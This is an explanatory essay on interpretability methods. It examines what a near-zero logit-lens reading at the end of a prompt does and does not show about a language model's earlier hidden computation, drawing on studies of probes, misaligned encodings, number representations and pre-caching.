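# What a zero logit-lens reading at the end of a prompt shows about earlier hidden computation

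## What does the logit lens measure, and what is a zero?

The logit lens takes a language model's intermediate states, which are the numbers it holds partway through a computation, and converts them into words the same way the model converts its final state. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use it to follow a prediction as it forms.

One use of the logit lens is to study whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer or the model had worked some of it out before writing. Given a hard question, a model that reasons in writing first writes a chain of thought, a text of intermediate steps, and then its answer. A researcher can apply the lens at the last token of the prompt, just before the writing starts, and look for the answer there. Sometimes the answer's probability is close to zero in every layer. Whether this means the model had not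 yet worked on the question depends on what the zero measures.

### Tokens, layers and positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its own output to the vector. The vector at a given position, meaning the place of one token in the text, is therefore a running total of everything the layers have added there. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, a study of whether multilingual models pass through English internally, write the update in a form equivalent to this:

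h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + f_l( h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, t) )

Here h(l, t) is the vector at position t after layer l, and f_l is the function layer l computes. The brackets contain the vectors at position t and all earlier positions. A mechanism called attention lets the layer use these vectors, but never those at later positions. When the model generates text, it stores two small vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token at each layer. It reads from this store, called the KV cache, to process each new token without reprocessing the earlier ones.

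The result is a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open-weight model from Google, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector, according to *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026). A 20-token prompt therefore fills 680 cells, 34 of which are in the last token's column.

At the top of a column the model performs three operations. First, it normalises the vector to a standard size. It then multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to give every token a score, called a logit. Finally, softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model computes such a prediction at every input position, which confused the novices for whom Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built a teaching tool in *PatchLens*. Only the prediction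 at the last position is used to choose the next token.

### The formula and where it came from

All vectors in the grid have the same length, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying those final operations early. That is the whole of the logit lens:

p(l, t) = softmax( W_U · norm( h(l, t) ) )

The lens has no trained parts of its own. At the last layer it must reproduce the model's real output, so comparing the two is an easy way to test the code. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a study of why models write words they have just been told to avoid, Rana (2026) ran this check on every prompt.

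Papers differ on whether to normalise the vector before reading it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) leave this step out of the definition in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) also reads the vector before normalisation. Dividing a vector by a positive constant keeps the tokens in the same order, but it flattens the distribution if the constant is above 1 and sharpens it if the constant is below 1. A probability of 0.01 in one paper therefore need not match a probability of 0.01 in another.

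The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described the method in a 2020 post titled *interpreting GPT*, which mainly examined GPT-2, with 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. According to the post, the intermediate readings "make intuitive sense". Very early layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and still later ones gave better guesses. The distribution was often close to the final one well before the last layer. One exception was a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked poorly until the very last layers, although the model must have kept some record of it to copy it.

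The post also gives two warnings that apply to zeros. The first is that the vectors probably hold other information that logits over tokens can't reveal, so the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". The second is that the lens can fail even when no information is lost. If a model performed the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotated the vector in some arbitrary way, the lens would return gibberish. The post suggests that real models mostly avoid this because adding to a running total makes it easy to keep one coordinate system throughout, and because a training penalty on large weights favours small, gradual changes. These are reasons to expect the lens to work fairly often, but they don't guarantee that it works for a given answer at a given layer.

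Later measurements show that zeros are common in the lower layers. Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 prompts with an obvious next word, such as a request to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. On the translation and fill-in-the-blank tasks, neither the correct Chinese token nor its English equivalent had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The distribution in those layers was nearly flat, with an entropy of about 14 bits, compared with about 15 for a uniform distribution over 32,000 tokens. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, uses readings only from the last ten layers because the lens can be poorly calibrated in earlier ones. A zero in the lower half of a model is therefore very weak evidence about its hidden computation, even when the answer is the next word, so any useful evidence has to come from the middle and upper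 layers.

The result also depends on which of those layers the researcher looked at. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) tracked English function words while a model prepared to write Norwegian Nynorsk. Their combined probability was 0.012 at layer 16, rose to 0.47 at layer 22 and had fallen to 0.03 by layer 33. Someone who sampled only layers 16 and 33 would have reported almost no English. Averaging over layers can also hide a peak. A probability of 0.68 in one of 34 layers and zero in the others averages to 0.02.

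### The next token need not be the answer

Training shapes the final vector at each position to predict the next token, so the logit lens also estimates the next token. That token is the answer to the question only if the answer comes next.

The answer usually doesn't come immediately after a prompt to a reasoning model. The next token may be "Let's", or "First", or a tag that opens the model's private reasoning, and the answer may be several hundred tokens away. Even a model that already had the answer would need to put its probability on "Let's", because it was trained to predict the next token. We should therefore expect a low reading for the answer by default, whether or not the model has it. A low reading isn't inevitable, since Zahedi and colleagues found that the answer quite often surfaces in Gemma's intermediate layers before any reasoning appears. Barez and colleagues also distinguish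 between what a model is likely to predict and what it is computing, and they treat the logit lens as a measure of prediction.

Researchers can remove the difficulty by making the answer the next token. Wendler and colleagues built their prompts that way, and Rana's prompts begin with an instruction to answer in exactly one English word. This makes a zero easier to interpret. But a model that must answer immediately is processing a different prompt from one that has room to reason, and it may well compute different things at the end of that prompt, so a zero on the direct-answer prompt may not hold for the reasoning prompt.

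### Probability, logit and rank

Softmax never returns exactly zero, so a "zero" in a lens plot is a small probability that the printed value or the colour scale rounds to zero. Its size also depends on the logits of every other token in the vocabulary.

For example, with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a vector at the end of the prompt might give "Let's" a logit of 20, the answer a logit of 8, and every other token a logit near 0.

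| Token | Logit | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's" | 20 | 0.9997 | 1 |
| The answer | 8 | 0.000006 | 2 |
| Each other token | about 0 | 0.000000002 | 3 or lower |

On any ordinary plot the answer's probability looks like zero, yet the answer ranks ahead of 149,998 other tokens and is about 3,000 times as probable as each of them. If the logit of "Let's" dropped from 20 to 0 and every other logit stayed the same, the answer would move into first place and its probability would rise to about 0.02. If the lens had no information and spread its probability evenly, each token would receive 1/150,000, or about 0.000007, which is close to what the answer receives when the logit of "Let's" is 20. Probability alone therefore can't distinguish this second-place answer from one about which the vector contains no information.

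Rank distinguishes these two cases because softmax preserves the order of the scores. The 2020 post used rank on the grounds that a model that has not converged may still have the eventual answer among its top three or top ten tokens. For multiple-choice questions, *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranks only the four option tokens at each layer, which excludes "Let's" from the comparison.

Ranks can also mislead. With four options, noise alone puts the correct one first a quarter of the time. In the full vocabulary, a researcher who checks 34 layers and several spellings of the answer is more likely to find a good rank by chance, and common words may rank well whatever the question. A useful check is whether the answers to other questions rank as well at the same spot. Zahedi and colleagues compared their readings against distractors for this reason. Raw logits need a comparison too, since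 adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

A small study from 2024 shows what looking below the first rank can turn up, and how hard the result is to interpret. Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a transformer from scratch with 4 layers and 34 million parameters. Each problem consisted of seven triples of digits, and the model had to say whether some three of the triples summed to zero, modulo 10, in every place. The training data mixed two formats. In one, the reasoning steps stood written out before the answer; in the other, a row of dots replaced them. (Whether large general-purpose models get any benefit from such filler tokens is a separate matter.)

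Bharadwaj applied the logit lens while the model wrote dots. In layers 1 and 2, the top tokens were mostly numbers from the problem and its intermediate sums. The dot began to appear among the top tokens at layer 3 and dominated at layer 4, often with a number in second place. Bharadwaj then changed the decoding rule to select the highest-ranked token that was not a dot whenever the dot came first. This recovered sequences that looked like reasoning steps and did much better than replacing the dots with random tokens. Bharadwaj interprets these results to mean that the model computes the steps in its lower layers and overwrites them in its upper ones.

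That interpretation goes further than the evidence. The model had learned both formats, so the second-place token may be what it would have written in the other format. The decoding rule also feeds each recovered token back into the model, which can then read its earlier steps and no longer needs to compute them internally. Bharadwaj did not intervene to test whether the second-place numbers contributed to the answer, and names the synthetic task and the small model as limitations. The evidence does support a narrower point about method, which is that a plot of top tokens at the final layer would have shown little besides dots.

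### Which token counts as the answer

A researcher has to decide which row of W_U corresponds to the answer before looking up its probability, and this choice is less obvious than it sounds.

"Paris" with a leading space and "Paris" without one are usually different tokens, and so are "paris" and "PARIS". To measure how strongly a model favoured a word, Rana summed over four styles of capitalisation, each with and without a leading space. A lens plot that tracks only one spelling can miss probability assigned to another.

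Answers that span several tokens are harder still to measure, because the lens scores tokens one at a time. Lincroft and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Rana tracks the first token of such words, which is a common solution, but many answers can share a first token. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give the example of "black", which could begin "black hole" or "black coffee". If a model splits numbers into single digits, the first token of 417 is just "4". Zahedi and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only single-token words, so their results don't cover the multi-digit numbers and phrases that are the answers to many reasoning problems.

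The right content may also appear as a different word. In the translation from "fleur", Llama-2's middle layers gave English "flower" a high probability while the correct Chinese character was still low. A plot of the Chinese token would have shown almost nothing in those layers, even though the meaning was already readable. *Language Defaults Before Content* reports a similar delay for whole scripts. When the target language was Russian, the total probability of all Cyrillic tokens was between 0.05 and 0.10 up to layer 23, then 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. Some researchers therefore count more words. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, for example, sums the probability of synonyms in 13 languages. Counting more words also produces more false matches, which the study reduces by applying a threshold of 0.1. The answer in the worked example would fall far below that threshold,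 despite ranking second out of 150,000.

### From a zero to "no computation"

Suppose the researcher has handled all this well, with sensible spellings, ranks next to probabilities, and every layer included. The reading at the prompt's end is still negligible. The conclusion that the model had not begun to work on the question takes three further steps:

1. The lens does not read the answer at this position, so the vectors at this position do not contain it.
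2. The vectors at this position do not contain the answer, so no vector anywhere in the prompt does.
3. No vector in the prompt contains the answer, so the model has done no computation that helps to produce it.

Step 1 assumes that the model stores the answer in a form that W_U can decode, which the rotation example puts in doubt. Step 2 assumes that anything the model has computed reaches the last position by the end of the prompt. The architecture does not require this, since tokens generated later can attend directly to every earlier position through the KV cache. Step 3 assumes that useful work always shows up as the answer itself. In one of Zahedi and colleagues' prompts, the answer is the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model that had identified Texas but not yet Austin would have done half the work, and a search for "Austin" could still find nothing.

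If each of the three steps has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole argument has only about a 51 per cent chance. If the argument fails, the conclusion might still be true, but the zero doesn't support it.

Researchers have taken these steps with varying amounts of support. In Rana's study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, the forbidden word has near-zero probability from layer 0 to layer 21. Rana takes this to mean that "the target is not yet activated", which is step 1. The answer is the next token in these prompts, so the reading isn't low because the model is about to output another word first, such as "Let's". But the reading still measures only what the output matrix can decode. Rana also replaced internal vectors with ones from a run without the prohibition, and doing so in early layers had no effect. This is good evidence about where the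 prohibition acts, but it doesn't show whether the word was already present in some other form.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, reach step 3 with evidence that a single column of zeros at the end of a prompt doesn't provide. They trained small transformers to compute chains of modular sums and products in which every intermediate value is known, using six internal "thought" vectors in place of written steps. With two operations in the chain, the lens gave the intermediate value an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at the thought positions. With four or more, only the last one or two intermediate values were reliably readable, and Liang and Pan conclude that the model had stopped working through the chain step by step. The success on short chains shows that the lens can read such values in this kind of model, which makes its failure to read them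 on long chains more informative. Liang and Pan also searched the input positions and checked the readings with trained classifiers and interventions.

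## Can the answer be at that token in a form the lens does not read?

A zero on the logit lens shows that the vector has very little component along the answer token's row of the unembedding matrix, W_U. The vector may still encode the answer in a direction nearly orthogonal to that row (a misaligned encoding). If models often encode answers this way at the end of a prompt, a zero there is weak evidence about whether they have worked on the question.

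### An example in three dimensions

Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, but three are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the answer is "Paris", and its row of W_U is (1, 0, 0), which points along axis 1. The row for "Let's" is (0, 1, 0). To get a token's logit, the lens multiplies the token's row and the vector coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. (The example leaves out normalisation, which in most current models only rescales each coordinate, so a 0 stays 0.)

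A layer partway up the stack computes the answer, Paris, and stores it as a 5 on axis 3, which changes the vector from (0, 2, 0) to (0, 2, 5). The logit of "Paris" is still 1×0 + 0×2 + 0×5 = 0.

A linear probe can still find the answer. It is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity from a model's internal vectors. If a researcher trained one on vectors from many questions, some with the answer Paris and some without, its weights would be about (0, 0, 1), and its output here would be 5.

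A later layer then copies the value on axis 3 to axis 1 by adding (5, 0, 0) to the running total, which changes the lens reading for the first time.

| Stage | Vector | Logit of "Paris" on the lens | Probe along axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model has the answer | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Answer on axis 3 | (0, 2, 5) | 0 | 5 |
| After the copying layer | (5, 2, 5) | 5 | 5 |

The copying layer did not compute the answer. If it copies only when the answer is the next token, the lens will show 0 for "Paris" in every layer at the end of a prompt whose next token is "Let's". The answer could still affect what the model writes later, because attention computes its keys and values from the vector with its own weight matrices, which can read axis 3 as easily as axis 1.

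### Hidden from one row, visible to others

Axis 3 is perpendicular to the row for "Paris", but it need not be perpendicular to the rows for all other tokens. In the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, W_U has 151,936 rows of 4,096 numbers each. The rows of a matrix this tall usually span the whole space, meaning that it has a set of 4,096 linearly independent rows. In that case, only the zero vector is perpendicular to every row. Anything the model adds to the vector must then change the logit of at least one token, and the complete list of logits is enough to reconstruct the normalised vector.

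If the toy vocabulary also contained "blue", with the row (0, 0, 1), the lens would give "blue" a logit of 5 as soon as the answer was on axis 3. A researcher who listed the top tokens would see an irrelevant word, and one who plotted only "Paris" would see no sign of the answer. In a real model, the effect would probably be small for each token and spread over thousands of them, few obviously related to the answer.

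Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The absolute cosine of the angle between them averages about 0.012, where 0 means exactly perpendicular and 1 means along the same line. A direction that the model uses for storage will therefore add little to the answer's logit unless training has aligned it with the answer's row of the unembedding matrix.

### Answers that become readable late

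Addition makes a good test because a researcher can calculate every digit and every carry. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, to add three ten-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems. The model writes the sum one digit at a time. The researchers compared how often a linear probe and the logit lens correctly identified each digit from the vectors the model used to produce it.

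| Layers | Linear probe | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–23 | Near chance | Near chance |
| 24–29 | Above 80 per cent | Low |
| 30–36 | High | Rises to match the probe |

For about six layers, then, a zero on the lens would have been a false negative. The probe probably wasn't doing the addition itself. The final digit of a sum is not a linear function of the numbers added (9 + 1 gives 0, while 8 + 1 gives 9), and the same kind of probe was close to chance at layer 23, even though the model had already processed the whole problem for 23 layers.

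However, these positions are inside the written answer, not at the end of the prompt. The next token is always the digit, and the model always finishes converting it into a form that W_U can read, so a researcher who checked every layer would have found it by about layer 30. The study therefore establishes that the conversion can be delayed, but a zero at every layer requires that it never happen at that position.

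There is some reason to expect the answer to be in a form the lens does not read when the next token is "Let's". A high score for the answer would take probability away from "Let's", so training should favour weights that keep the answer out of its own token's direction, at least in the top layers. This is a theoretical argument, though, and Zahedi and colleagues found answers in Gemma's intermediate layers, so the tendency isn't universal.

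Wen and colleagues also found information in the final layer that the lens can't display. Suppose the digits in one column add up to 14 and the column to its right carries 1. The model should write 5, just as it should if the column adds up to 15 and nothing is carried. The lens shows "5" in both cases, but the vectors differ. At a digit in the middle of the sum, probes on the final layer identified the carry 97 per cent of the time and the last digit of the column's own total 99 per cent of the time. So a vector can still contain intermediate values when its lens reading shows only the next digit.

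A similar delay appears in TabPFN, a transformer that predicts a missing value in one row of a table from the other rows. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) found that a linear probe could read the model's numerical answer from about layer 5, whereas the lens converged on it only at about layer 7 or 8. They describe the output for such problems as a single number, so the output matrix has one row, and the lens misses any part of the hidden state perpendicular to that row.

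This comparison is weaker evidence than the one from addition. For expressions of the form a·b + c, Gupta and colleagues could also read a·b and c from the answer token at layer 5. A linear probe can add those two quantities itself, so its success doesn't prove that the model had already added them. Their formula for the lens also leaves out normalisation.

### Present but not output-aligned

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) treats a gap between the lens and a trained reader as a separate category. Billa studied when steering vectors work. These are directions that researchers add to a model's internal vectors to change its output. At each layer, Billa measured how often the lens's top token was the correct answer, first using the model's internal vector as it was and then after a small trained network had added a correction to it. For Gemma-2-2B, the main model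 in the study, the network had two layers and about 2.4 million parameters.

The two accuracies define three situations. If both are low, Billa concludes that the model does not yet represent the concept at that layer. If both are high, the concept is readable through W_U and steering usually works. If only the trained network has high accuracy, the concept is "present but not output-aligned", and a simple steering vector fails. For example, on the arithmetic prompts, such as "2 + 5 = ", the lens identified none of the answers at layer 18 of 26, while the trained network identified 88 per cent. By layer 23 the lens had reached 69 per cent.

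These readings come from the end of the prompt, where the answer is also the next token. They are limited evidence of misaligned encoding, because a network of this size can compute some of the answer itself rather than only read what the model has computed. On prompts that continue a sequence, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", the network was right more than half the time at layer 1. It could do this by learning that "Thursday" follows "Wednesday", using only the identity of the last day from the model. On the geography prompts it reached 100 per cent, while Gemma itself answered only 60 per cent correctly, so some of the network's correct answers may have come from its training.

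The category also covers less than Billa claims. Billa writes that the trained network's accuracy is above 0.7 at layer 15 for all five groups of prompts, but a table in the same paper shows that it first passed 0.5 at layer 19 on word transformations (such as "The opposite of hot is") and at layer 20 on analogies. For both groups, the lens started to work slightly before those layers, though by a lower threshold of 0.1.

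Across 24 groups of prompts, each with two possible answers, peak lens accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strength of steering, depending on the model. A high lens reading is therefore a fairly good sign that a direction can affect the next token. The accuracy of a trained linear classifier was not a useful guide, because it separated the target answers from the others more than 93 per cent of the time at every layer, including layer 0, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. A small demonstration suggests that the lens is also a guide to effects on later text. Billa added a direction for "Paris" to prompts about London. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, where the lens's top token was correct 20 per cent of the time, this made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". At the middle layer, where lens accuracy was zero, it had no effect,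 and a second model showed the same pattern. The demonstration covers one pair of cities and one simple kind of steering vector, so it does not show whether an answer that the model itself stores in some other direction can affect later tokens.

### Counts and the rows for digits

In the studies so far, answers become readable before the output. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, argues that some answers never become readable before the output, and that this explains why language models are bad at counting.

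Garcia gave Qwen3-8B short passages and questions such as how many cats they mentioned. The correct count was 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12. Linear probes on the model's hidden vectors predicted the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997 at the best layer. (An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.) When Garcia applied the lens to the same vectors and considered only number tokens, the highest-scoring token was correct at most 23 per cent of the time. Always guessing the same count would have been right 17 per cent of the time. At the last token of the prompt, the lens's accuracy was higher, peaking at 42 per cent at layer 26 and reaching 39 per cent at the final layer.

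Garcia then compared the probe's direction with the number tokens' rows of W_U. The absolute cosine averaged 0.016, compared with 0.013 for random directions, and was at most 0.032 at any layer. A probe for the token the model was about to write had a cosine of 0.115 with the output rows, so closer alignment is possible in a space of this size.

The proposed cause is training. Each time the next token is "3", training pushes the row for "3" towards the vector that came before it. Most of those vectors come from text such as dates and lists, so the row points towards their average and has almost no component along the count direction. To test this, Garcia retrained the digit rows on counting problems. The cosine rose from 0.007 to 0.028, and accuracy reached 52 per cent. Retraining on arithmetic left the cosine at about 0.01, and accuracy fell from 25 to 18 per cent.

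If these results hold, they are more relevant to zeros at the end of a prompt than the addition study is, because the count is not readable even at the final layer. There are several reasons for caution.

One limitation is that the work comes from a single independent researcher, and its baselines are hard to reconcile. When the unmodified model writes freely, its accuracy at this kind of counting is 7.2, 38.8, 25.5 or 0.1 per cent, depending on the wording around the question and on how much the model is allowed to write. Garcia warns readers not to compare these figures with each other. The rank of the correct digit, out of about 152,000 tokens, varies even more. In one analysis its median rank at the last layer was about 55,000. In another, the digit for a count of 7 ranked 70th and the digit for a count of 1 ranked 9th, which is too high for the digit to count as strongly hidden from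 the lens.

The most impressive probe score is the least relevant because it comes from an average over the vectors at every mention of the animal, and no single position in the model holds that average. A researcher must already know which words to count in order to compute it. The R² was 0.977 even at layer 0, the lowest layer measured. Depending on how the layers are numbered, this is either before any attention has run or after only one layer of attention, so the model has had little chance to count. The probe may be using some regularity in the artificial passages that correlates with the count. Garcia's shuffled-label control rules out memorisation, but it doesn't rule out such a regularity.

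Results from the last token are more useful. A layer-2 probe had an R² of 0.993 on new prompts and, after rounding, gave the right count 96 per cent of the time. Layer 2 is still early, so the worry about artificial passages remains. Retraining the rows for the nine digits, with the rest of the model fixed, raised next-token accuracy from 14 to 61 per cent when the choice was limited to digits. This amounts to training a linear probe on the final vector, and it shows that the vector held more information about the count than the original rows could extract.

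The small cosines also need careful interpretation, because the probe's direction runs from low counts to high ones. Movement along it can favour "9" over "1" but can't single out "5", so we shouldn't expect it to match the row for "5" even in a model that counts well. Part of the zero also comes from competition with other tokens rather than from misalignment. The digit rows are shorter than most, which puts their logits at a disadvantage. When Garcia tripled the length of these rows without changing their direction, the model's accuracy over the full vocabulary rose from 0 to about 26 per cent, the same as when only digits could be chosen.

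### Near-zero readings from models that answer correctly

The lens fails even more clearly in omnimodal models, which process video, sound and text together. *Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 500 film clips with multiple-choice questions. The standard questions described the clip accurately. The misleading ones changed one detail, such as calling a maroon shirt blue, and the correct response was an option that pointed out the error. The researchers used the lens to read the probability of the correct option's letter at the last token of each prompt.

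The lens worked on standard questions for most of the models. For three of them, its highest reading in any layer was close to zero. The table shows these three and, for comparison, one model that the lens could read. The first figure for each model is for questions about vision, and the second is for questions about sound.

| Model | Standard questions answered correctly | Peak lens probability of the correct letter |
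|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 75% / 71% | 0.005 / 0.007 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 66% / 67% | 0.002 / 0.004 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 57% / 54% | 0.035 / 0.040 |
| OLA | 71% / 72% | 0.704 / 0.693 |

The researchers looked at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, which the models chose 54 to 75 per cent of the time. The last vector in the column determines what the model writes, so the near-zero readings can't mean that the vectors lacked the answer.

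Normalisation is an obvious possible reason for the lens to miss the answer. The final normalisation in these models, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its overall size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Unlike the division, the weights can change the ranking of the tokens, so a mistake with them could ruin a reading. According to an appendix on implementation, the researchers applied each model's own trained final-normalisation weights at every layer, in the same way for all eight models. Five of the eight gave readable results, so the procedure doesn't by itself explain the other three. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it may suit the lower layers badly, but at the last layer it is the same normalisation that the model uses.

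(Normalisation may be to blame elsewhere. In Billa's tests of a small Qwen model with 28 layers, lens accuracy on geography was 0.002 at layer 27, while a lens with a learned correction scored 0.576 there. Billa attributes the difference to normalisation. If layer 27 is the model's last, the plain lens should have reproduced the model's own answers, and the low score would point to an error in the code or in how the vectors were extracted.)

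Nguyen and colleagues suggest instead that the three models hold the relevant signal in directions that W_U does not read. This might be true of the intermediate layers, but it can't be true of the correct letter at the last layer, where the model uses W_U to compute its output. When they passed the final vectors through the normalisation and W_U, they recovered the models' scores for the six option letters exactly. The zeros may have arisen because the reported peaks leave out the last layer, because the lens tracked one spelling of the letter and the model wrote another, or because some other token had nearly all the probability while the right letter still scored higher than the other five. The reported figures aren't enough to tell which of these happened. In any case, anyone who took the zeros at face value would have drawn the wrong conclusion about these models, so there is good reason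 to test the lens first on answers known to be present.

The paper's other evidence for misalignment is that linear probes succeeded in all three models, with accuracies between 79 and 99 per cent. But the probes classified whether a question was misleading, while the lens was used to look for the letter of the answer. A model could detect that something is wrong with a question without having chosen an option, so the probes' success doesn't show that the letter was there in another form.

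Much of that success could also come from the wording of the questions. A classifier that used only the questions' word frequencies detected misleading questions with an accuracy of 73 per cent for vision and 71 per cent for sound. One based on sentence embeddings, which summarise a text's meaning as a vector, reached 67 and 57 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues then removed from the models' vectors whatever predicted the text and trained new probes. Except in Baichuan-Omni-1.5, these reached 77 to 81 per cent for vision, only 3 to 7 points above the word-frequency classifier, and 65 to 70 per cent for sound, which is below that classifier. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 scored almost 100 per cent at layer 2, but the standard and misleading questions use the same clips, so it's hard to credit this to a comparison between the clip and the question. The researchers exclude that model from some of their summary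 statistics.

### Circles, spirals and non-linear codes

The three-dimensional example stored the answer as an amount along one axis, but models may represent numbers in more complex ways. Wen and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) that suggests language models represent numbers on helices (spirals) and add them using trigonometry. They also cite Levy and Geva (2025), who found that models encode a number digit by digit in base 10, with a circle for each digit.

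If the digit n lies on a circle at an angle of 36n degrees, its coordinates are cos(36n°) and sin(36n°). No single direction orders the digits from 0 to 9. The first coordinate, for example, is 0.81 for both 1 and 9. A linear regression that predicts the digit as a quantity will therefore do badly, although the vector specifies the digit exactly.

A reader with a separate row for each digit can do much better. If the row for digit k has the coordinates cos(36k°) and sin(36k°), its logit is cos(36(n − k)°), which is highest when k equals n. For n = 4, the logit is 1 for "4", 0.81 for "3" and "5", and −1 for "9". The lens can read a circle if the rows of W_U are arranged this way. If they have no component in the plane of the circle, every digit gets a logit of 0. A helix adds a coordinate that grows with the number, and the same condition applies.

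Such a code also makes it riskier to track only the first token of a larger number. If a model encodes 417 on three circles, one for each digit, a reading for "4" will at best detect the hundreds digit, even if the model has fully computed the other two.

The shape may also change from layer to layer. Wen and colleagues found 0 and 9 far apart in the final layer of Qwen3-4B, whereas they would be neighbours on a circle. But the vectors in that layer cluster around the output rows for the digits, so there could still be a circle in earlier layers, where the lens reads nothing.

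A circle is a feature that needs more than one dimension. Billa cites Engels and colleagues (2024) for evidence that language models contain such features, and Csordás and colleagues (2024) for encodings that are not linear. In a non-linear code, even a perfectly chosen set of rows can fail to distinguish the answers. Suppose a model represents "yes" by giving two coordinates the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and "no" by giving them opposite signs, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average vector is (0, 0) for both answers, and no straight line separates the two "yes" points from the two "no" points. Multiplying the coordinates together does separate them, since the product is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

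The lens and a linear probe would both fail on such a code, but a later layer could still use it, because transformer layers contain non-linear steps. The answer may therefore still be there when both methods fail. How often this happens in large language models is uncertain. Csordás and colleagues found their example in small recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and have a different design from transformers.

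## Can the computation have happened at other tokens?

Even a perfect method for reading the vectors at the last prompt token would cover only that token, and the model can also use the vectors at earlier tokens when it writes its output. The model could therefore compute an answer or an intermediate value at an earlier token and use it later without the result appearing at the last prompt token.

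### How information gets past the last token

The route runs through attention. In each layer, the model compares a query from the current position with the keys of that position and all earlier ones. This gives each position a weight, and the layer adds up their values in proportion:

o(l, s) = Σ a(s, j) · W_V · h(l−1, j), summed over all j ≤ s

Here o(l, s) is what attention in layer l adds at position s, a(s, j) is the weight on position j, and W_V is a learned matrix that turns a vector into a value. The formula leaves out normalisation and shows only one attention head. A layer has many heads, which do this in parallel with different matrices. Each earlier position has its own term in the sum. The term for position 8 contains the vector at position 8 and no vector from the prompt's end.

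Suppose that a 20-token prompt mentions Dallas at position 8, asks for the capital of the state it is in, and tells the model to reason first. The model could handle it as follows:

1. While the model processes the prompt, layers 1 to 10 add information about Texas to the vector at position 8.
2. Layer 11 computes a key and a value from that vector, and the model stores both in the KV cache.
3. The model writes 30 tokens of reasoning, and at position 50 the next word should be the name of the state.
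4. Layer 11 at position 50 puts a large weight on position 8 and adds its value to the running total. The layers above turn this into a prediction of "Texas".

Position 20, the end of the prompt, is not involved in this. Step 4 would still work if a researcher deleted that position's keys and values from the cache. The lens could show zero for "Texas" at every layer there, and the reading would be accurate because those vectors would contain nothing about Texas. This problem differs from misaligned encoding, and a better decoder at the same position would not solve it.

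Hidden information can only move to later positions and higher layers. A result computed at layer 30 of position 8 is available to later positions from layer 31 onwards. Each new position starts at the lowest layer with only the token the model has just written, so the model can bring a result back to that layer only by writing it down. If a result first appears near the top layer, the model has few layers left in which to use it.

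The one exception to the argument is when the answer is the next token. The vector at the prompt's end must then determine the answer by the final layer, wherever the model did the work. With a reasoning prompt, the same requirement applies to the position just before the answer, which may be hundreds of tokens later.

### Whether models prepare for later tokens

The architecture allows this route, but a model will use it only if training has led it to. When a model predicts a token badly, training adjusts the weights along every path that led to the prediction, including paths through the keys and values of earlier positions. Training can therefore reinforce computation at position 8 that is useful only for the prediction at position 50.

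Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) called this pre-caching. They contrasted it with the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis that features useful for predicting the next token also happen to be useful later. They found clear pre-caching in a synthetic task. Their results for ordinary language modelling fitted the breadcrumbs hypothesis better, though larger models did more pre-caching. If the breadcrumbs hypothesis usually holds, the vectors at the end of the prompt should mostly hold information that helps predict "Let's", and information about Texas is more likely to be at "Dallas", where it helps predict many possible continuations.

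*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tried to read several upcoming tokens from a single hidden vector. In ordinary text, hidden vectors seem to contain little information about tokens far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) trained linear probes on three large open-weight models to predict the token the model would write k places later. By k = 8, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. Preparing ahead is more useful when a particular later word matters, as in multi-step questions and rhymes.

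### Texas at the city token

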